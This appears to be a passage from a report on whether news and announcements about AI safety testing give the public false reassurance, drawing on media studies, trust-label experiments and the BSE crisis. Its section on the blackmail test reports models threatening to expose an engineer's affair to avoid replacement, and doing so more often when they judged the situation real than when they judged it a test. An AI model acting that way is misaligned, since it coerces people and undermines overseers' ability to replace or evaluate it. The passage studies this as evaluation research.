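The number of participants makes the testing sound more thorough than it was. If each of the 2,200 people took one 50-minute turn, they provided about 1,800 hours of testing in total. That is about 230 hours for each of the eight models, or about 11 hours per model for each of the 21 challenges. Much of that time came from people who had never tried this kind of testing before.

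The event still had value. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues for public red teaming for reasons that have little to do with reassurance. Red teamers try to find all the ways a system might do harm, and many specialists have urged developers to involve the public and other third parties. The paper also acknowledges that red teaming is no "silver bullet" and lacks a coherent theory. Using a large and varied crowd is a sensible way to look for unexpected problems, but "evaluated thoroughly" was the wrong way to describe the event.

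The Associated Press undercut the officials' reassuring description while the conference was still going on. It ran a story from the event under a headline that began "Don't expect quick fixes". The story reported that the findings would not become public until about the following February, and that repairing the flaws would take time and millions of dollars.

### What studies of AI news have found

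The Associated Press may have been unusual, and only studies of many articles can show how journalists generally treat AI. The best-known early study, summarised in the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, supports the critics. The 2018 research examined eight months of reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives that were new. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was six times as many as relied on government and nearly twice as many as relied on academics.

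Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem at hand. J. Scott Brennen, the study's lead author, argued that by amplifying companies' self-interested claims, such coverage makes AI look like a private commercial concern and "undercuts the role and potential of public action". This is nearly the critics' whole argument, and he made it years before most people had heard of red teaming. But the study measured what the articles contained, not whether public action weakened as a result. The AI products of 2018 also included running shoes, so the findings may not apply to coverage of safety tests.

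More recent research finds that the press is warier of AI. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. More articles stressed benefits (46 per cent) than costs (37 per cent). But most contained no grandiose promises, and complaints that AI had fallen short of expectations were more common than hype. Over half of the articles mentioned AI's technical shortcomings, and about a quarter raised concerns about power, regulation and oversight. Hype usually took up only a sentence or two and came from somebody in the industry.

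The article's sources mattered a great deal. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product discussed, and they counted university researchers developing it as having one.

| People cited in the article | Number of articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
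| Only people without a stake, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The subject of a story influences both its sources and its tone, so we can't conclude that consulting a critic makes an article more sceptical. A reporter writing about a new product tends to talk to its makers, while a reporter investigating a scandal looks for former employees and politicians. Costs still predominated in a fifth of the articles that cited only people with a stake, because the reporters had voiced their own doubts. This was much more common at *The New York Times* than at *The Wall Street Journal*.

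Still, the pattern gives some reason for concern about coverage of safety tests. The company that releases a model has usually built it, run most of the tests and written the system card. A reporter on a deadline who relies on that card is writing the same kind of article, one that cites only people with a stake. Some companies now print comments from outside evaluators in their system cards. These give the reporter a second view, but only from evaluators to whom the company gave access.

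The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a second study with similar findings on hype. João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, and found more tension and uncertainty than cheerleading. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. The coverage also tended to present AI as inevitable, whatever its eventual effects, which Magalhães thinks served the interests of large technology companies.

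An article can be gloomy about AI and still treat every release as inevitable, so counting hopeful and fearful articles would miss this complaint. Readers of such an article might treat a safety test as a measure of how worried to be, without asking whether anyone could use the result to stop the release.

A third study suggests that these questions make up only a small part of the news. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to find and classify the harms reported in more than 12,000 articles, published by news outlets in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Among American articles, 37 per cent dealt with social, economic or environmental harms and 31 per cent with malicious use. Only 20 per cent dealt with the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems themselves, the category that would presumably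 include most safety tests. Within that category, left-leaning American outlets tended to write about weak safeguards, and right-leaning ones about catastrophe or human extinction.

The coverage does not sound reassuring, but the researchers selected articles that mentioned harm, so they could not have found much that did. They also had to leave out most articles behind paywalls.

No study appears to measure how journalists report safety tests in particular. Allaham and colleagues observe that research on AI news seldom engages much even with risks in general. For the press, the second premise therefore rests on individual examples and inference from coverage of AI as a whole. The coverage studied is also getting old. Vicsek and colleagues analyzed articles from July 2021 to June 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, and they report that studies of coverage after the launch differ on whether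 the tone became more worried. None of these studies covers 2025 or 2026, when models became far more capable and their tests received more news coverage.

### The blackmail test

The most famous safety test of 2025 made the news because a model did badly. In the test, which Anthropic's system card describes, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Testers let it read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

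The model often threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. It did so in 84 per cent of runs in which the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values, and more often when the new system had different values.

In the same passage, Anthropic said it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84 per cent figure therefore measures how often the model chose blackmail when it knew a usable secret and its only alternative was to accept replacement, not how often an office using Opus 4 should expect threats.

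The headlines were too short to explain the test's setup. The BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", and the technology site TechCrunch had "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The model did behave this way in the test, but a person who saw only the headlines would not learn that the engineer was fictional or that the testers had closed off every other way out. The BBC's reporters mentioned the forced choice further down, so their article could alarm people who saw only the headline while informing those who read it through.

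Both headlines also made the behaviour look like a defect of a single product. In June 2025 Anthropic published a follow-up study that tested 16 models from several developers in similar situations. In one scenario, run 100 times per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. Chance could easily explain the difference between 79 and 80 per cent, but not the finding that models from five companies usually chose blackmail in this scenario.

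Anthropic again stressed that the test had forced a choice between failure and harm, and said it knew of no such case in actual use. Even with those caveats, the result is not trivial. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, and it blackmailed the victim more often when it took the situation to be real. This counts against some people's dismissal of the test as play-acting that any clever model would see through. The blackmail rate was 55.1 per cent in the samples where the model concluded that the situation was real, and 6.5 per cent in those where it concluded that it was being tested.

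Anthropic reported in 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had a perfect score on this evaluation, meaning that none resorted to blackmail. A headline saying that Claude had given up blackmail would be as misleading as the earlier ones, though falsely reassuring rather than alarming. The improvement may be real, but the score alone cannot establish it, because Haiku 4.5 had shown clear signs of recognising the scenario and the test had been well known for months.

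This case counts against the view that publicity about tests makes AI look safe. The coverage left out the test's conditions, as critics would predict, but the omission made the result look worse. News values probably explain much of this, since an AI system that threatens to reveal an affair is more newsworthy than one that accepts its replacement. If journalists report failures more readily than passes, reassuring accounts of tests will come mainly from companies and officials, who have their own reasons to publicise a pass.

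### Reporting that explains the tests

Some journalists have investigated the tests themselves. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) looked at how researchers had built popular AI benchmarks and what the benchmarks measured. Maarten Sap, who had helped to create one of them, called the benchmarks "pretty fundamentally broken". Experts were most worried about companies that advertised their scores in areas such as medicine and law. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, said poor benchmarks survive because people keep using the same test to compare new models with previous ones.

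Reporting of this kind continued as outside testing grew. In September 2026, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) covered the expansion of Anthropic's and OpenAI's work with outside evaluators. According to the summary at the top of the article, there were many questions about the state of the science and the independence of the field, which a company describing the same expansion could have left out.

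Two months later Huo checked a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety. When OpenAI announced its pilot programme, NPR reported that it appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Neither a launch announcement nor a frightening headline would have given readers that comparison. Public radio stations in Minnesota and Oregon carried Huo's articles, so they were not only for specialists. Still, two careful articles from one reporter are weak evidence of what most people see.

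Reassuring accounts of safety tests are mostly short and come from people with something to promote. They include launch announcements that give the amount of testing but not the results, official statements that equate a promise to test with a promise of safety, and probably news articles whose only source is the company. Headlines cause alarm when they report a striking failure without explaining how the testers produced it. Informative accounts are longer, and either give the test conditions along with the result, as system cards often do, or compare what a company said with what it did.

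On this evidence, the second premise is about half right. Companies and governments have presented narrow testing as broad assurance, sometimes explicitly. The press has a history of relying on industry sources, but according to more recent studies it is cautious about AI, and its best-known story about a safety test frightened people. Nobody seems to have collected evidence that the media makes AI look safe. The evidence against launch announcements and official press releases is stronger, and legislators and corporate buyers are likely to receive those directly.

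## What people infer from an approval, an audit or a safety label

The critics' third premise is that when a launch announcement mentions extensive testing but leaves out the results, readers assume the results were better than they were. The announcement misleads readers only if they make that assumption. Researchers have asked whether people make similar assumptions about drug approvals, company audits and labels on AI products.

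Much of this research measures trust, but this report's premise is about mistaken beliefs. A person who trusts a product more after experts have examined it may be reacting sensibly. To find false reassurance, a study has to compare what people believe about a check with what the check covered.

### Drug approval

In the United States, a company can't sell a new prescription drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Approval means the agency judged that the drug's benefits for a stated use outweigh its known risks. The benefits may still be small, and the drug may have serious side effects, including some that nobody has discovered yet. *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products*, a presentation by Schwartz and Woloshin, two doctors at Dartmouth Medical School, gives the example of Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug. It went off the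 market soon after approval because of two cases of an unexpected and often fatal brain infection. It came back after researchers identified risk factors, but new cases then appeared among patients in the low-risk group.

In 2011 the two doctors published a randomised trial with 2,944 adults from a national research panel. They found that 39 per cent wrongly believed the FDA approved only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25 per cent that it approved only drugs without serious side effects. A quarter also wrongly thought that companies could advertise only extremely effective drugs.

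The trial then tested whether a short explanation helped. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one with evidence that it prevented heart attacks and one with evidence only that it lowered cholesterol. They also chose between a new heartburn drug and one that had been on the market for eight years. A control group received no explanation. A second group read that lower cholesterol does not always mean fewer heart attacks, and that the safety of a new drug takes time to establish. A third group read the same explanations and advice about what to ask for.

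In the control group, 59 per cent chose the drug that prevented heart attacks, compared with 71 per cent of those who read an explanation. For the older heartburn drug, the shares were 34 and 53 per cent. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* quotes the study's conclusion that explanations without advice "worked as well" as those with it. So a lack of information explained some of the poor choices, though nearly half of those who read about the heartburn drugs still chose the new one.

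Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) notes that the trial was limited by its use of hypothetical choices. Another limitation is that the trial's main outcome was which drug people chose. Someone could pick the older heartburn drug and still believe that the FDA approves only very effective medicines.

These results are the strongest evidence for the third premise, because they compare beliefs about a check with the facts. But FDA approval is a real hurdle, even if people overrate it, because the decision is made by a regulator that can refuse. A news report that a company "tested" its model describes no such decision, so readers might infer much less from it. Or they might infer just as much, if they think of products such as medicines and cars, which a failed test can keep off the market. Anthropic's comparison of its evaluations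 to flight tests encourages the second reaction. We can't learn from the drug trial which reaction is more common.

### The expectation gap in auditing

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly. Auditors check samples of transactions and look for errors large enough to matter. A favourable opinion does not guarantee that the company is well run or will survive the year, and a competent auditor can miss a well-hidden fraud.

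When a company collapses soon after a favourable audit, people ask what the auditors were doing. Sometimes the auditors did their work badly, but in other cases the public expected the audit to cover something it didn't. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit covers and what auditors do.

ACCA, an international body for accountants, surveyed 11,000 members of the public in 11 countries for its 2019 report *Closing the expectation gap in audit*. Many expected auditors to detect all fraud or prevent companies from failing. The report divides the expectation gap into three parts: a knowledge gap, where people are wrong about what auditors do; a performance gap, where auditors do less than their own standards require; and an evolution gap, where people want more than the standards require.

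Only the knowledge gap is a misunderstanding on the public's part. ACCA represents accountants, who look better if public ignorance explains most of the disappointment, so its survey deserves some caution. The survey also had no randomised groups, so it cannot show whether audit reports, news coverage or guesswork produced the mistaken beliefs.

The survey suggests that misunderstanding can persist for a long time, since company audits are far older and more familiar than AI safety tests. The three-part division is also useful for AI, though a performance gap is hard to identify because AI testers have few agreed standards. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, for example, and there is no professional minimum to compare that with. The survey gives less support to the critics' next premise. Most respondents wanted auditing to develop so that it would prevent company failures,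 which suggests that people can overrate a check and still demand more from it.

### Labels that certify an AI system

A certification label shows buyers that a product has met a set of criteria. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed a sample of 302 Swiss adults that matched the national population by age and gender. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations, then rated their trust in the AI for each use from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced a real Swiss label for digital services and asked people to rate their trust again, assuming the AI had earned the label.

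Average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes cases and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by about 8 and 5 points, respectively. These effects are small to medium by the usual conventions. They may be somewhat inflated, because the same people answered before and after a presentation about the label and could easily guess which way their answers were expected to move. No group answered twice without seeing the label.

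The label certifies compliance with 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, such as encrypting data in transit. None of the criteria that the paper describes covers how often a medical AI gets the diagnosis right. Some interviewees noticed this and wanted accuracy figures, and some warned that a label without them could lead to "blind trust". That worry is close to the critics' argument, but the survey did not test it. Someone might reasonably trust a labelled diagnostic system nine points more because it keeps medical records secure.

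The interviews came closer to measuring misunderstanding. Eleven of the 12 participants said the label's definition of security covered what they had in mind, but only two said the same of its definition of "fair user interaction". A single label can therefore communicate one criterion well and another badly. Twelve interviews are too few to estimate a rate for the population, but they suggest that people are less likely to misunderstand familiar technical words than moral ones. In this respect, "safe" is probably closer to "fair" than to "encrypted".

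de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the problem of asking people twice. They ran three experiments in which some participants saw an imaginary AI system with a label for "trustworthy AI" and others saw it without one. In the first two, the system screened job applications. The simple label was a plain mark, and a more complex one also listed seven principles for trustworthy AI. Participants rated the system on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how many points higher the ratings were with a label.

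| Experiment | People in the experiment | Belief in the system's competence | Belief in its goodwill and integrity | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, simple label | 128 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| Second, simple label | 232 | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| Second, label with principles | 232 | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| Third, label with principles | 846 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

All the effects are positive, but their sizes vary a great deal. The first two experiments used the same scenario and simple label, and both recruited people through social media and direct messages. Yet the label's effect on perceived competence was more than twice as large in the second experiment, a difference that chance does not easily explain. The third experiment is the best guide because its sample was large and representative of the British population. It also found the smallest effects on perceived competence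 and on intention to use the system. The effects did not differ significantly between a system that screened job applicants and one that recommended music, although Scharowski and colleagues had found larger effects for high-stakes uses.

In these experiments, the principles listed on the more complex label raised trust further, although participants weren't told how anyone had checked those principles. An announcement that lists the areas a company tested might raise trust in the same way. Participants also agreed more, on average, with six statements about the goodwill of the hiring system, MyJob, when it had a label. One of the statements was "MyJob cares about my well-being". Experts can't certify that a program cares about anybody, so some participants may have read too much into the label. But this was only one of the six statements, and the label did describe the system as trustworthy,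 so participants who believed it were mostly taking the researchers at their word.

In the third experiment, people who had seen a labelled system also trusted a second, unlabelled system less and were less willing to use it. The researchers had told them explicitly that the second system had no certification. News reports seldom mention what a rival has failed to test, so the effect may be weaker outside the laboratory. If it does occur there, publicity about one company's tests could make people warier of companies that publish none.

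All these participants received much more information than a news reader would. In the third experiment, they read that a specialist foundation had awarded the label, that a panel of experts had verified the product, and that the criteria came from a European Commission expert group. Someone who reads only that a company "tested its model extensively" doesn't learn what the criteria were, who checked the results or whether the model passed. The effects in these experiments, half a point to a point on a seven-point scale, are therefore more likely to be an upper limit for news readers than a typical result.

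### Seals that change little

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that trust seals generally did not affect participants' trust in AI systems. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The researchers had filed their plan in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a favourable result.

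The same study found that people understood seals about verification the least, even though verification was what they wanted most. This could produce an expectation gap, because people who want a check without understanding it are less able to notice what it leaves out.

OwnYourAI's *Explained or Certified?*, a consulting firm's summary of an experiment with 436 people, reports that AI seals had no effect on trust, but explanations of how the system worked improved people's understanding of it. A seal can also do harm. *Why So Skeptical?*, an online experiment with 757 participants, examined the seals that websites display to reassure customers. Participants who were sceptical about a seal suspected manipulation, mistrusted the company more and felt less protected.

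The results may be mixed because people start from different levels of trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), which studies certificates for automated investment advisers, describes the idea of a "tipping point", in which a label helps a system that people distrust but adds nothing once they find the system trustworthy enough. The Swiss results fit this idea, since the label helped more with the high-stakes uses, which began with lower ratings, but the British results fit it less well.

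There is better evidence that a label's effect depends on who issues it. Wischnewski and colleagues found that a seal had an effect only when people trusted the institution behind it. The Swiss interviewees insisted that auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they certify. Other consumer research has found that people approve of government certification most and prefer nonprofit certifiers to commercial ones.

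This finding counts against the critics when the developer is the only tester. If people discount seals from issuers they do not trust, many of them will presumably also discount a company's praise for its own tests. The finding is less reassuring when the announcement names an outside evaluator. People who distrust the company could still trust the announcement because it names a government institute or a nonprofit, even if that evaluator tested one narrow ability and had no say over the release. An experiment could easily test this by changing only the evaluator's name in the announcement.

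### Whether reassurance makes people less careful

OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an online experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, people who were told that the system had a certificate reported more trust than the others (3.53 against 3.19 on the study's scale) and less vigilance (3.67 against 3.87). This is direct evidence that certification can make people less vigilant, but the drop was small, at 0.2 points.

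After people had used the system, the certificate also no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance, and the system's reliability mattered most. When a system performed badly, people were more disappointed if it was certified, and their trust suffered. The certificate had one benefit that the critics would not predict. When the system was unreliable, the certificate led people to follow the AI's advice more often when it was correct.

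Experience can correct a belief about accuracy within an afternoon, because users soon see whether a system identifies bacteria correctly. It is much less likely to correct beliefs about rare or hidden dangers. A person could use a chatbot daily for years without learning whether it would help someone make a pathogen. The quick recovery in this experiment is therefore reassuring about ordinary errors, but it is weak evidence about the severe harms that many safety tests check for.

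What people say about an AI system also doesn't reliably show how much it influences them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. A notice that they were talking to an AI made no measurable difference. Warnings about flattery made the chatbot seem less objective, and a warning about the effects of flattery also lowered ratings of its answers by 0.14 standard deviations. But the warnings had limited effect on how far people took the chatbot's advice, and they felt just as well understood.

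This result is a reason to be cautious about any study that relies on ratings of imaginary products, because someone who reports one point more trust in a hiring system on a questionnaire may be no more likely to apply for the job. It does not show that favourable labels also fail to change behaviour, since it concerns warnings rather than reassurance.

### What people assume without being told

Some false reassurance may exist before people read anything about testing, although the critics blame it on how companies and journalists describe tests. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 participants imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light-style label indicating low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Trust, intention to use and the price people thought fair all rose with the level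 on the label. Participants rated products without a label about the same as products with the intermediate one.

Pfeuffer regards this as a bias, which seems a little harsh because guessing in the middle is reasonable for someone with no information. Earlier research cited in the paper is more troubling. It found that people often assumed, without good grounds, that AI products already had safeguards, including systems for healthcare and for managing staff. Those people were wrong about supervision, which is half of what false reassurance means, even though no system card had misled them.

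People may also think they recognise marks for checks that never took place. Amtivo, a company that sells certification, showed 1,560 British adults three invented trust marks, and 31.9 per cent thought they recognised at least one. Seventy-two per cent had never checked whether a trust mark was genuine or did not know how to. Amtivo has an interest in making people worry about fake marks, and recognising a logo doesn't mean relying on it. Still, the result shows how easily a survey can collect confident answers about a check that doesn't exist.

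People's existing assumption that they are protected supports the critics' view that the public thinks AI is better supervised than it is. But if people would think so even without hearing about safety testing, accounts of testing are not the only cause, and more careful announcements would leave much of the misunderstanding in place.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle the matter, in which people read a real account of an AI safety test and then say what the testers examined, who the testers were, and whether they could have stopped the release. Participants in the drug trial answered questions about what an approval means, and those in the label experiments answered questions about trust. Neither kind of study covered all three points or used an account of an AI safety test.

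A short account of SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra could truthfully report that outside experts tested the model before release and that its developer fixed a fault they had found. A reader who concluded from this that independent experts had approved the model as safe would be wrong about both the scope of the tests and SecureBio's authority. It is on record that the tests concerned biology and that SecureBio had no power to block the release.

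Because people already assume some safeguards exist, the experiment would need a control group that read the same launch announcement without the passage on testing. If 40 per cent of this group believed that an outside body had approved the release, and 50 per cent of those who read the passage did, the passage would account for only ten percentage points of the error. A third group could read a version that stated the limits of the tests, for comparison. Participants should be able to answer "don't know", and the researchers could include a question about an invented regulator to show how many people were guessing.

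Such a study would not have to be large. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 50 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384

Three groups would come to roughly 1,150 people, less than half the number who took part in the experiment on flattering chatbots.

The readers who matter most for the rest of the critics' argument would be harder to recruit. The participants in the label experiments were consumers or members of the general public. A legislator's adviser may read an announcement more sceptically than they did, or may be too busy to read past its first paragraph. A company buying AI for its staff may have a lawyer ask for the full test report. Advisers and corporate buyers would each need their own sample. If the people in a sample who read about the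 testing made no more mistakes than the control group, the third premise would fail for that kind of reader, no matter how many mistakes both groups made.

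## How trust responds to official reassurance and to stated uncertainty

The experiments on approvals and labels mostly measured people's reactions within a single sitting, so they can't show what happens when an institution repeats a reassurance for ten years and then has to withdraw it. The British government did this with BSE, or "mad cow disease", and an official inquiry later examined the records.

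### Ten years of safe beef

British government vets identified BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle that closely resembled scrapie in sheep, in late 1986. Both belong to a family of untreatable brain diseases that also includes Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) in humans. The cattle had caught BSE from their feed, which routinely contained the processed remains of other animals.

Scientists at the Ministry of Agriculture suspected that BSE was scrapie that had jumped to cattle. This was reassuring because scrapie was common in British flocks and nobody had found evidence that eating infected sheep gave people CJD. But if BSE had another origin, scrapie's record was irrelevant. Even if BSE did come from scrapie, it might still infect people, because experiments had already suggested that nobody could predict which species a strain would infect after its first jump.

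The ministry did little to find out. An obvious experiment was to feed scrapie-infected material to cattle and see whether they developed BSE, but nobody started it until 1996, according to van Zwanenberg and Millstone in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency. A random survey of slaughtered cattle would have shown how many healthy-looking animals carried the disease into the food supply. The only such survey, in 1999, was limited to cattle that could not legally be used as food. The statement "there is no evidence of harm" therefore stayed true for years partly because few people looked for evidence.

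Officials knew that a lack of evidence did not mean there was no risk. One of them wrote to colleagues in early 1988 that there was no evidence that people could catch BSE, "but we cannot say there is no risk". In May 1990 the government's expert advisers warned that nobody could justify saying categorically that the risk was zero. On 7 June the agriculture minister assured Parliament that science had clearly shown British beef to be "perfectly safe".

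Some officials meant less by "safe" than the word suggested. Sir Kenneth Calman, a former chief medical officer, had signed several statements that beef was safe. FWi's *Safe beef 'did not mean zero risk'* (1998) reports that he later told the inquiry he had meant the risk was negligible, in the way that a safe driver may still have an accident. That is a normal use of the word, but the public couldn't tell that he meant it this way, and the minister had ruled out that reading by calling beef "perfectly" safe.

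On 20 March 1996 the British health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, announced that ten young people had contracted a new form of CJD, probably from BSE. By September 2000 there had been more than 80 cases. The BSE Inquiry (2000) concluded that the government had not lied when it reassured the public. Ministers had believed that the risk to people was remote, and they had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. But it also concluded that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake".

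The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) reports that some statements failed to explain that beef was safe only if the meat trade followed the precautions introduced in case BSE could spread to people. The public therefore took them to mean that BSE could not spread to people at all, which contributed significantly to the feeling of betrayal in 1996.

### How the reassurance got in the way of precautions

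The critics argue that reassurance weakens oversight because the public then demands less oversight. The BSE crisis suggests that reassurance can also make it harder for the regulator to act. Once ministers had said that beef was entirely safe, any new control raised the question of why a safe product needed one.

The records that van Zwanenberg and Millstone quote show officials reasoning this way. In September 1989 they discussed mechanically recovered meat, which machines strip from carcasses and which was known to contain scraps of potentially infectious nerve tissue. The minutes record the possible danger, followed by "It was agreed not to raise it." A few months later, environmental health officers proposed that slaughterhouses take the meat off cattle heads before splitting the skulls, which would have kept brain tissue from contaminating it at very little cost. Civil servants talked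 ministers out of it, arguing that new rules "would fuel debate on BSE generally" and lead to demands for more.

The people who had to enforce the precautions heard the reassurance too. The ministry maintained that its ban on brains and certain other organs in food was scientifically unnecessary. Inspectors who made unannounced visits in 1995 found about 48 per cent of slaughterhouses breaking the rules on these organs. A representative of the enforcers said they had been given the impression that the rules might be "a bit of window dressing". This is one person's explanation, given after the scandal broke, and slaughterhouses could also save money by breaking the rules. Still, it's plausible that people take less care over a precaution if the body that imposed it says it isn't needed.

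Van Zwanenberg and Millstone judge the ministry's motives more harshly than the inquiry did. The inquiry found that the ministry had not favoured farmers over consumers. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone find this hard to reconcile with the evidence, since the ministry had to promote the food industry as well as protect the public, and its chief vet had warned early on that publicity might lead to "hysterical demands" and damage exports. This dispute is of limited importance to the critics of AI testing because, if the inquiry is right, a reassurance can do this much damage even when the people giving it are sincere.

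### What carries over to AI

The closest parallel is that the ministry's reassurance left out a condition. The government considered beef safe provided that slaughterhouses removed the dangerous parts. Likewise, the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra reliably refused to help SecureBio evade DNA screening only when its full safeguards were on. Someone who said only "the model refuses such requests" would make the ministry's mistake of omitting the condition.

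The conflict of interest is also similar. The ministry both promoted beef and judged its safety, much as an AI developer sells a model and runs most of its tests. In both cases, a clean record may be for something different from what people encounter, such as scrapie instead of BSE, or a simulated office instead of a real one.

But the ministry could control information in a way that no AI company can. At first it largely kept what it knew about BSE to itself, and for years it was reluctant to give infected tissue to outside scientists. Anyone can experiment with a released AI model, and developers publish some alarming results themselves. Variant CJD also took years to appear, so nobody who ate beef in 1990 could learn from experience that the minister was wrong. BSE is therefore a better guide to the rare and hidden dangers of AI than to a chatbot's everyday errors, which users soon notice.

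BSE is also a famous failure, so it can show how reassurance goes wrong but can't be used to estimate how often. Governments often say that a product is safe and turn out to be right, and those cases don't lead to three-year inquiries.

### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

The BSE story fits the asymmetry principle, which holds that trust builds slowly but a single mishap can destroy it. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued for this principle in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993).

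*A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes a study in which Slovic and colleagues gave people 45 statements about how a nuclear power plant was managed. The statements included good news, such as that the plant kept good records of its operations, and bad news, such as that its record-keeping was poor. Bad news lowered trust in the managers more than good news raised it. The one striking exception Slovic found was the news that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant and have the legal authority to shut it down. This news about oversight raised trust substantially, and by more than news about good behaviour did.

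If the same holds for AI, it partly weakens the critics' case. News that a model had passed a test would add little to most people's trust, so false reassurance would be less of a worry. Publicising passes would also be a poor strategy for a company, since one bad failure could destroy more trust than many passes had built.

However, participants in the nuclear experiment may have been responding to how informative the news was rather than to whether it was bad. People expect a power plant to keep good records, so they learn almost nothing from hearing that it does and much more from hearing that it doesn't.

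Existing opinions matter as well. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones did. But people with clear views on either side mostly interpreted events to fit those views, and most of the British public opposed such food at the time, so much of the asymmetry could have come from opponents outnumbering supporters. This does not explain all of it, because bad news still had more effect than good news on people with intermediate attitudes. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which covers two surveys about the nuclear and food industries, also contains evidence that both the type of news and people's earlier trust mattered.

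Eiser and White are more optimistic than Slovic about rebuilding trust. They report that one kind of error, a false alarm, can even increase trust in an expert. It might persuade people that the expert puts safety first. They also found that news about a policy affects trust more than news about a single event, because a policy covers many cases.

That last result should worry readers of AI launch announcements. If Eiser and White's finding applies to AI, a statement of policy such as "We test every model extensively before release" will do more for a company's reputation than a specific test result such as "this model attacked the forbidden target in none of its attempts", even though the policy statement contains no information about how any model performed.

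### Admitting uncertainty

Institutions often make confident statements because they fear that admitting doubt will make people trust them less. Researchers can test whether it does by giving some people a number alone and others the same number with a statement of how uncertain it is.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, did this in five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC News website. The topics included immigration and global warming. Some people saw the uncertainty as a numerical range, and others saw it in words, for instance that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

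People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words. When it was given as a numerical range, people became a little less confident in the number but did not lose trust in whoever had supplied it. As AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* points out, people should be less confident in a number once they learn that it is uncertain. That drop in confidence is a success because it brings the reader's belief closer to the evidence.

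*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021), a larger study during the pandemic, had similar results. It surveyed 10,519 people in several countries. Giving a range around a COVID-19 statistic slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

Stating uncertainty in words may be worse for trust than stating it in numbers, because readers have to guess how large the uncertainty is. Readers who see "Unemployment fell by 100,000 (between 80,000 and 120,000)" can tell that it almost certainly fell. "Unemployment fell by about 100,000, but there is some uncertainty" leaves open the possibility of a rise, and a suspicious reader may wonder whether the writer is hiding one.

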